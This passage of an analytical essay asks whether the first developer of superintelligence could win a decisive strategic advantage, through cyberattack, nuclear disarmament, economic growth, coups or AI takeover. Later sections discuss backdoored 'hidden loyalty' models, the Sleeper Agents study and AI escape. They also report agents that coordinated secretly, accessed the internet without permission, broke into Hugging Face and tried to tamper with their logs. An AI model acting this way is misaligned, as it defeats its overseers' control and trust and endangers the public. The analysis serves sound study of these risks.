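Now suppose the leader keeps gaining 1 unit a month but stops all copying. The follower then gains only its own 0.2 units a month, so the gap grows by 0.8 units every month. A follower that has stayed six months behind for years may therefore quickly fall further behind if it loses access to the leader's work. How easily the leader could cut off that access depends on how the follower gets it.

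Stealing the leader's model weights would narrow the gap more than any other single step. In the table above, a rival that copied the weights in month 16 and got them running in month 17 would have software at 128 when the leader's was already at 512. The leader's software would be four times as good as the rival's, instead of 14 times as good. But one theft provides only the model as it was that day. The rival still needs chips to run it and the skill to train the next one, and the gap can reopen unless the thefts continue.

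In distillation, a follower sends a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This doesn't require a break-in, since anyone with ordinary customer access can try it. But it normally works only on models that the leader has released, and it can't take the follower much beyond the model it is imitating.

Methods spread when staff change employers and when developers publish papers. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during a takeoff, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. A leader making ten times as many discoveries would then lose a smaller share of them. He was not confident about this, since new AI tools could help spies as well as the people trying to stop them. He later said it was unclear whether losing a smaller share of discoveries would offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

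Rivals can also keep up without copying anything. Developers with similar numbers of chips can run similar numbers of experiments and automated researchers, so they may well find many of the same improvements on their own.

Some evidence suggests that developers catch up where they are weak. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used data from LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For categories such as coding and mathematics, they compared each developer's gap to its best rival with how much its next model improved. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers they could test. They couldn't tell from these data how much of the catching up came from copying.

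They also prove that rivals converge under certain conditions, including strongly diminishing returns to investment. Their model has no feedback loop in which a better AI system speeds up its developer's research, so the results may not hold once AI does the research.

### How a leader could get away

The simplest way for a leader to prevent distillation is to keep its best model for its own research. Rivals can then imitate only an older model, and they may not know how far behind they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that have agreed to slow down but see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

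Keeping innovations private can cost a developer revenue, and Kokotajlo's review notes that rivals who sell theirs might overtake it. A company can reduce that cost by selling an older model while using the newest one internally. The review also lists ways that being ahead helps a company stay ahead. A known leader attracts staff and investment more easily, may get more data from its larger user base, and can lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

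Unequal computing power could make the lead in calendar time grow as well. Suppose two developers in Chan and colleagues' example start on the same day with the same software, but one has half as many chips and can therefore run half as many automated researchers. With the example's value for the returns to extra researchers (λ = 1.40), each doubling takes the smaller developer 2.6 times as long. The larger developer completes nine doublings in 17 months and the smaller one in about 45. With a more cautious λ of 0.8, the smaller developer takes 1.7 times as long and still ends up about a year behind. This calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Including them would probably put the smaller developer further behind.

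So far, though, developers have matched older models with far less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took about a tenth as many calculations as training OpenAI's GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. A follower can save computing power by using methods that others have already found, without repeating the failed experiments that led to them. The comparison covers only the training of the two models, and a developer with more chips can also run many more experiments.

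### Measured gaps between developers and countries

The easiest gap to measure is between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up slightly from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The capability gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

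The statistical test counts uncertain cases in open models' favor. If an open model must have a strictly higher estimated score than the older model to count as having caught up, the lag rises to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

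The leading American companies are much closer together. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so even the order is unclear. Anthropic's model, released in mid-April, scored about the same as the one Google had released eight weeks earlier, a lead shorter than some training runs.

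The LM Arena data also show the field becoming more crowded. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% and its margin over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the votes. However, people choosing the better of two answers may not notice differences that matter a great deal for AI research.

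Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long ago an American model had first scored more than one point above that day's best Chinese model. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. This largely repeats the comparison between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. In April 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used its own tests and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

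Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. According to Business Today (2026), the report put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months if scores rise slowly, or if a test is too easy to separate the best models. A larger difference can also go with a short lag. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index when the best closed model scored 60, but yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that it matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier.

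How large a developer's lead appears to be depends on the test, as the reaction to Kimi K3 shows. When the Chinese company Moonshot released this model in July 2026, it finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which is based on votes, and cost 40% less. American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might be gone. British and American government testers then assessed the model's hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models. The hacking result is probably more informative than the text ranking about a contest for military or strategic advantage.

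Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) offers another reason to distrust similar scores: closed models have tended to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with the same results. *How far behind are open models?* points out a possible bias in the opposite direction. The first model to cross a threshold on a test often got a lucky score, and if testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky, which would make the measured lag too long. Comparisons with the past are also slow to reveal a breakaway, because they measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed one.

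A larger problem is that these comparisons cover only released models, and Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable ones. If a closed developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open developer publishes its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Between two closed developers, the measured lag could be too long or too short, and the developer that appears to be behind may have the better model but not have released it.

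Even the measured lags could become large gaps in capability during a fast takeoff. On the growth path in the table, a two-month lag, like those between the leading American companies, would make the leader's software about eight times as good as its rival's by month 17. A seven-month lag, the average between the United States and China, would make it about 70 times as good. Both figures assume that the followers have as many chips as the leader and can no longer copy its work. The gaps would be smaller if the followers could still copy it, and larger if they had fewer chips.

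## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how superintelligence might give one

Even if a developer's software is 8 or 70 times as good as its rival's, the developer or the state behind it still has to turn better AI into a source of power that other countries can't resist, copy or wait out. The third premise of the argument is that a leader could do this before anyone else responds. People who accept this premise have several routes in mind, some of which would take weeks and others decades.

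### What counts as decisive

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage is complete world domination. A company that sells the first superintelligent model might make more money than any company in history and still fall short of that standard, because governments could tax it, regulate it or seize its data centres.

A large military edge also falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the example of Russia in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. The United States still can't make Russia's leaders give way on the issues they care about most, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

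A monopoly on a technology doesn't necessarily give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, because the technology may be too weak to dominate anyone, or the monopoly may end before its holder uses it. A decisive advantage also differs from a singleton, since a state with the advantage might never create one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI-enabled "superweapon" might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue adversaries in most conflicts, but their nuclear derrents would still work. With a "strategic monopoly" on power, it would upset the nuclear balance too and could decide its rivals' fate. Only the strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's standard. The paper classes even a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear.

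In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale uses a more practical definition. Under it, an actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. It wouldn't have to govern anybody, but it would have to be plausibly willing to act, whereas Bostrom treats willingness as a separate question. A disease that would kill 99% of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

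Which evidence is relevant depends on the definition. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues that being much stronger isn't enough for a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. Those wars show how hard it is to impose a government on people who resist, but they are much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to wreck a rival's laboratories and chip factories, which might be all that Pimpale's definition requires.

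### The atomic monopoly and the Spanish conquests

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States did not gain control of the world in those years, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

In 2014, Katja Grace's reading group debated whether the United States had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or never had one. One member suggested that the Americans could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons they had, then built more while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it, and it might have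 responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The reply is persuasive for the first year or so, when the bombs were few and the bombers would have had to get past strong air defences.

The later period is a better test of willingness to use an advantage. Pimpale argues that the closest analogue to a lead in superintelligence is the period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower balked at the death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Winter-Levy adds that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack and didn't want to look like the aggressor. The case shows that a country in the lead can choose not to use its advantage, but a more ruthless government might have chosen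 differently, and we don't know what would have happened if the United States had attacked.

People who think a small lead can be decisive prefer the example of the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions, and Cortés took only about two years. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the defeat of the Aztecs to illustrate how badly the only country with superintelligence might outmatch its rivals.

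Members of Grace's group objected that the Spanish were also helped by the diseases they carried, by taking leaders hostage, and by the empires' local enemies, who joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. That is a fair answer, but it means the conquests depended on the Aztecs' and Incas' internal divisions as well as on Spanish weapons.

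Spain's advantage was also regional. The Aztecs couldn't learn to make steel and ocean-going ships in two years, but France and the Ottoman Empire already had comparable weapons, and Spain never dominated either. A rival a few months behind in AI seems closer to France's position than to the Aztecs'.

### Aschenbrenner's case for military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the most influential military argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years means in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition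 lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technology was better but not miraculous, consisting of guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and improved sensors and tank sights.

Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. This fits his estimate of a century of technological progress in a decade, since at ten times the normal pace, a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons takes two to three years to build.

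Aschenbrenner's further claim, that a lead of months could be decisive, requires much faster weapons development. For three months to match 20 to 30 years of normal progress, development would have to run at 80 to 120 times its normal speed, including testing and manufacturing. He therefore relies on weapons that the first superintelligences might provide before anyone deploys them widely, such as hacking that shuts down whole militaries, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons.

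Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI could be decisive against a country with today's AI, but doubt that any single step in capability would be. Suppose we number levels of AI capability, and level 30 is decisive against level 15 but not against level 29. Then reaching level 30 first achieves little if the nearest rival is at level 29. They add that a rival could keep catching up by stealing models, because AI companies' security, which experts generally rate 2 or 3 out of 5, can't stop a determined state.

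Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state has the advantage only if it stays in control of its AI. An intelligence explosion fast enough to produce a huge lead would leave less time for caution and make losing control more likely, and nobody wins the race if the AI escapes everyone's control. They don't consider any of these arguments conclusive, and say only that states should modestly lower their estimate of what winning is worth.

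### Cyberattack

A cyberattack needs the least material of any route to a decisive strategic advantage, and it could also be the fastest. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but, as Pimpale notes, cyberweapons need only a computer. A leading developer with superhuman AI hackers could run thousands of copies against different targets at once, and might find serious weaknesses within days.

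Turning those weaknesses into a reliable attack would probably take longer. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker usually has to keep hidden access to the target's networks, and might be discovered. It can't rehearse on the real nuclear command system, because a rehearsal could look like the start of a war. So it has to practise on a replica, which is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

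Defenders can patch their software, switch to backup networks and use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, even the leading cyber powers have managed few attacks with a very large impact in past wars. But human hackers carried out those attacks, and nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more.

An attack that shut down a nuclear-armed country's electricity and banks would severely harm it, but the country could still launch missiles from its submarines. Unless the attack also disabled those missiles, it would give the leader subnuclear dominance at most, and perhaps only until the victim restored its systems.

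### Faster weapons research

Weapons research needs test ranges, factories and raw materials as well as ideas. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that people who fear or hope for sudden dominance neglect the difference between having ideas and having the means to carry them out. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. Narayanan's slides on the paper separate the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into products, and the diffusion of those products among users who have to adapt to them. A more capable model is an invention, and in their view its capability does not automatically become power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish calls this view the heart of the disagreement.

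A superintelligence might design a better missile in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it, find out why the first ones fail, manufacture thousands and train an army to use them. Governments hurry when they feel threatened, so they would probably adopt such a weapon faster than societies adopted electricity, but adoption would still depend on factories and people.

Large weapons take especially long to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to worry that defenders may be unable to modify their forces quickly enough to keep up with an AI-equipped adversary. A leader that wanted new submarines would face the same delays. Small drones are much quicker to make, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that slow progress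 in robotics could limit how fast any country can mass-produce weapons.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects cheaper engineering to matter most. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. Two public rocket companies spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and both categories are mostly desk work.

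But if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their present costs, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall steeply. Pimpale thinks they would, because much of the price of components also pays for engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

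### Disabling a rival's nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to every route to a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that can still destroy the leading country's cities can refuse its demands. In Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world".

Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could take that ability away from a rival: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive the first strike.

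Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines. Pimpale describes how radar satellites might look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites might search down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones might follow whatever the satellites found.

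Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most drones have little endurance. A defender could also jam their signals or mislead them with recordings of submarine noise. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Truck-mounted missile launchers are a better target for AI. Governments already collect more satellite images than analysts can examine, and picking out launchers is the sort of pattern recognition that AI does well. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

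The attacker also has to destroy nearly every weapon. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or about 33%. If the chance for each is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all is about 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives and fires back. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, since one flaw in the tracking method could spare many weapons at once, and a method that worked perfectly would find them all. But the attacker couldn't test the method in advance to learn whether it was flawed.

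*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, argues that even a low probability of one mobile missile surviving could be enough to deter an attack. But American planners have long considered losing two cities very different from losing twenty. In their view, an attacker that could destroy most of an arsenal might make more credible threats even if some weapons survived. How much damage a government would accept is a political question that better AI won't settle.

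Cutting the command network might not prevent retaliation either. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Missile defence has to track and hit warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, within about 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, so the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, but that is a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale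 forecasts a tenfold saving, which would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and a rival could still add cheap decoys or smuggle in a bomb by sea.

Most of this would take years. The first satellite of the American radar constellation is due to launch in 2028, and Pimpale's forecast is for the mid-2030s. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, so an attacker may have more to destroy by then.

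The exception is better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects. This would need no new satellites or shipyards, so it could improve within weeks, and Winter-Levy concedes that rivals might not know. This is probably the most dangerous possibility in a fast takeoff. A president would still have to stake the country on an AI system having found every weapon. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks such findings will remain doubtful because AI can also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his suggestion that AI may act as a "fog of war machine".

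Moral restraint may also weaken. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that governments have been willing to start. Eisenhower's objection would then be weaker.

### Outgrowing the world economy

A country might achieve dominance without attacking anyone if its economy became vastly larger than everyone else's combined. Take a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and suppose that AI raises its growth to 30% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. Its output starts at one-third of everyone else's, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or 1.262, every year. It has half of world output when the ratio reaches 1:

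t = ln 3 / ln 1.262 ≈ 4.7 years

To have 99%, it needs a ratio of 99, which is 297 times the starting value:

t = ln 297 / ln 1.262 ≈ 24.5 years

After six months, its share has risen from 25% to about 27%. A country with a lead of months would need far faster growth, as the same calculation shows:

| Growth of the leader's economy | Time to 50% of world output | Time to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
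| 30% a year | 4.7 years | 14 years | 24.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.7 years | 5 years | 8.6 years |
| Doubles every month | 1.6 months | 4.8 months | 8.2 months |

Aschenbrenner thinks growth in the tens of percent a year is plausible. At 30%, the leader would have about 77% of world output after a decade, which fits his prediction that leading economies would by then "trounce" the rest. Growth at that rate would give little advantage to a leader whose nearest rival was six months behind.

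Growth might also keep accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models a world in which AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The largest country would eventually outgrow all the others if countries didn't trade, but they do. If the United States tried this alone with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it.

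A country therefore needs more than half of world output before the process works in its favor. Forethought suggests that the United States might pass that mark, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%, though Britain's rise took generations. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and could try to outgrow the countries they exclude.

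The excluded countries could still copy the leader's technology, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI might be to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making these very profitable sales. A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects less copying once AI systems do the research, because human spies would be useless if no human held the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone, given a head start of years, or perhaps months. The rest of the world would still have to refrain from attacking it or cutting off its trade.

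Forethought also works out how fast a single company would have to grow to have more capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company buys $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before others match its AI, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI reaches human level, but has since said that the AI available after a software intelligence explosion makes monthly doubling more plausible.

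### Mass persuasion

To persuade people, an AI would need little beyond chips and access to their screens. Pimpale lists social engineering among eight possible pathways to decisive advantage, and Kokotajlo's reading of the Spanish conquests suggests how it might work. An AI could win allies inside other countries and set their factions against one another. If it could keep a rival's government from agreeing on a response, it wouldn't have to persuade the whole population. One member of Grace's group compared this to the Italian mafia, which not only steals but also weakens the police from within.

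An AI could hold a billion conversations in a day, but turning changed opinions into control of a government takes elections, appointments or a coup, which happen at human speed. Threatened governments could block foreign services or use their own AI to expose an influence campaign. Winter-Levy says the record of states using information operations, sanctions and cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents is extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". Superintelligence might do much better than human propagandists, so this record doesn't rule out gaining control through persuasion, but it is hard to see how the leader in AI could count on doing so within a few months.

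### Using a lead before it disappears

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into an advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and needs two years to build a missile shield. By the time it finishes, its rival has had equally good AI for 21 months and has probably used that time to build decoys and new missiles. If the leader instead launches a cyberattack after three weeks, the rival has not had time to catch up.

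The quick routes seem the least likely to bring domination on their own, and most of the routes that might bring it take years. The leader could try to combine them. For example, a cyberattack that set back a rival's AI research by a year would extend a three-month lead to fifteen months, and the leader could use the extra time to build weapons or attack again. Rivals who expected this would have reason to act first.

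A rival doesn't have to match the leader's AI to avoid domination, as long as the leader can't be confident of destroying or stopping almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons. The third premise therefore holds only if the leader can overcome this deterrent, by one route or a sequence of routes, before the rival catches up or finds a way to protect its forces.

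## Who would hold the advantage: a company, a state or the AI itself

The advantage from developing superintelligence first could go to the company as an institution, to a few people inside it, to the state that has power over it, or to the AI itself. Arguments about the first developer usually treat it as a single actor that either uses its advantage or doesn't. But a frontier developer consists of thousands of employees under a chief executive and a board, is subject to a government, and runs AI systems that may not follow instructions.

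### What each holder would need

To use superintelligence against the rest of the world, a company, a state or the AI itself would need the model's weights, data centres to run them in, a workforce to carry out the plans, and either armed force or a way to make other people's armed force useless. None of the three starts with all of these.

| Holder | Has at the start | Still needs | Who could stop it |
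|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Weights, skilled staff, some data centres | Armed force, secure supplies of chips and electricity | Its government, its suppliers, its own staff |
| A few people inside it | Authority over training and over who uses the best model | Armed force, and either secrecy or their colleagues' help | Colleagues, directors, police |
| The state | Armed forces, police, courts | Weights, and people who can improve the model | Its own courts, legislature and officers, and nuclear-armed rivals |
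| The AI | Speed, and many copies of itself | Computers that nobody else can switch off, and some way to act physically | Anyone who notices in time and controls the computers |

A company acting as an institution is probably the least likely contender to dominate the world, because its own government could stop it with ordinary police. It also depends on other firms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also run data centres it uses and could switch them off. A company could overcome these obstacles if its AI gave it something like a decisive cyberweapon before officials understood what it had, or if the government took its side.

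A government has soldiers, but it would have to get the model's weights and the experts from a company. Like a company, a government is also made up of separate actors, so a president or an intelligence chief who controlled the model could use it against the rest of the government.

One reason to worry about small groups is that they might be able to take over a state. A few people with a superhuman model and no army would find it hard to fight a state, but taking one over could give them control of its army and perhaps nuclear weapons.

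### How AI could make a coup easier

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

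AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If AI systems fly the drones, analyse the intelligence and run the ministries, a head of government could have them obey him personally, and no officer could refuse his orders. This wouldn't require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Chan and colleagues argue that, in the longer run, automating the main functions of the state reduces the number of people who have to go along with a seizure of power.

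Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a model. Suppose the chief executive of the invented company Tern Labs has two trusted engineers train its model to serve him whenever it gets the chance and to behave normally until then. The model does most of Tern's research, so it trains the same loyalty into its successors. Three years later the army buys Tern's software to control its drones. The software passes every test because nobody knows what to test for. The drones then turn on the government when the chief executive wants them to.

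A few people could also have exclusive access to the best model. If only Tern's leaders can use a system that surpasses every human strategist, hacker and weapons designer, they can gain influence for months while no one else has comparable advice. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of important decision-makers as one use of such access.

### Objections to the coup argument

An AI in a data centre can't arrest legislators, occupy ministries, guard power stations or deal with crowds, so a coup would still need people or robots for these tasks. While armies consist of people, commanders who keep control of their troops can arrest the plotters. Building a private robot army would require factories and take years, and neighbours would notice.

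The best reply is that plotters don't have to build a robot army, because governments that fear their rivals will automate their own armed forces. But that automation also takes years, so a robot army is unlikely to carry out a coup during a takeoff that lasts months, unless much of the army is already automated by then. In the short run, the danger comes mostly from people who already command armed force, such as a head of government who gets exclusive use of a superhuman model. A company executive would first have to forge orders, blackmail generals or win them over.

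Hidden loyalties are also hard to build. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a simple version for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But recognising a date is much easier than working out, years later and without a signal, that the time for a coup has come. The plotters would also have to hide the training from colleagues, although this would get easier as AI took over the research and fewer people looked at the details.

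If several developers have models of similar strength, a government can buy from more than one of them and use one firm's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with audits and wider access to the best models. Checking one model with another works much less well if the leading developer is far ahead, since a weaker model may miss loyalties hidden in a stronger one.

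They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. An AI that put the law above its boss's orders would refuse, as the KGB officers did in 1991. This protection lasts only as long as the plotters can't retrain the model, so it depends on who can change the model's training without anyone else's approval.

### If nobody controls the AI

The company, the plotters and the state would all lose the advantage to an AI that pursued goals of its own.

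Chan and colleagues describe how a fast takeoff could give the advantage to the AI itself. As people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to catch problems and the skill to fix them. They can't yet rely on AI for oversight, and recent models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its makers') could sabotage the training of its successors or escape from the computers its developer controls.

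OpenAI's agents have already done a limited version of the second. The company gave about 1,200 of them a set of hacking tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This fell far short of a bid for world power, and the agents didn't keep control of anything important. But an AI that wanted to escape its developer would need the same abilities, and Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form hard-to-contain networks outside their operators' computers.

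Coup plotters who replace human staff with AI escape the checks those staff provided, but they also lose the people who might have noticed the AI misbehaving. Even if the coup succeeded, the AI could take control of the country from them.

The chance of losing control also changes the case for getting there first. Suppose a developer has one rival, which rushes whatever happens. If the developer is careful, it has a 40% chance of winning the race and an 80% chance of controlling what it builds. If it rushes, it has a 60% chance of winning, but whoever wins has only a 60% chance of staying in control. Count a controlled victory for the developer as 1, a loss of control as 0, and a controlled victory for the rival as v. The two choices are then worth:

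careful: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × v = 0.32 + 0.36v

rushed: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × v = 0.36 + 0.24v

Rushing is better only if v is below 1/3, meaning the developer thinks a world run by its rival would be less than a third as good as one it ran itself. If the rival would respond by being careful too, and the odds of winning stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 1/6. If both were certain to control their AI at any speed, rushing would be better for every v below 1.

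The numbers are invented, and others would give different thresholds. Still, someone who wants to race has to believe either that hurrying adds little to the risk of losing control or that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control. People who argue for racing often defend the second belief at length but simply assume the first.

### What company rules can and can't prevent

Anthropic's rules are a useful test of whether corporate governance could stop a few people from taking the advantage for themselves. The company became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

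Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that divide control of the company and carry no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, uses its share to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

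According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), new stock can't dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The trust's share has no expiry date.

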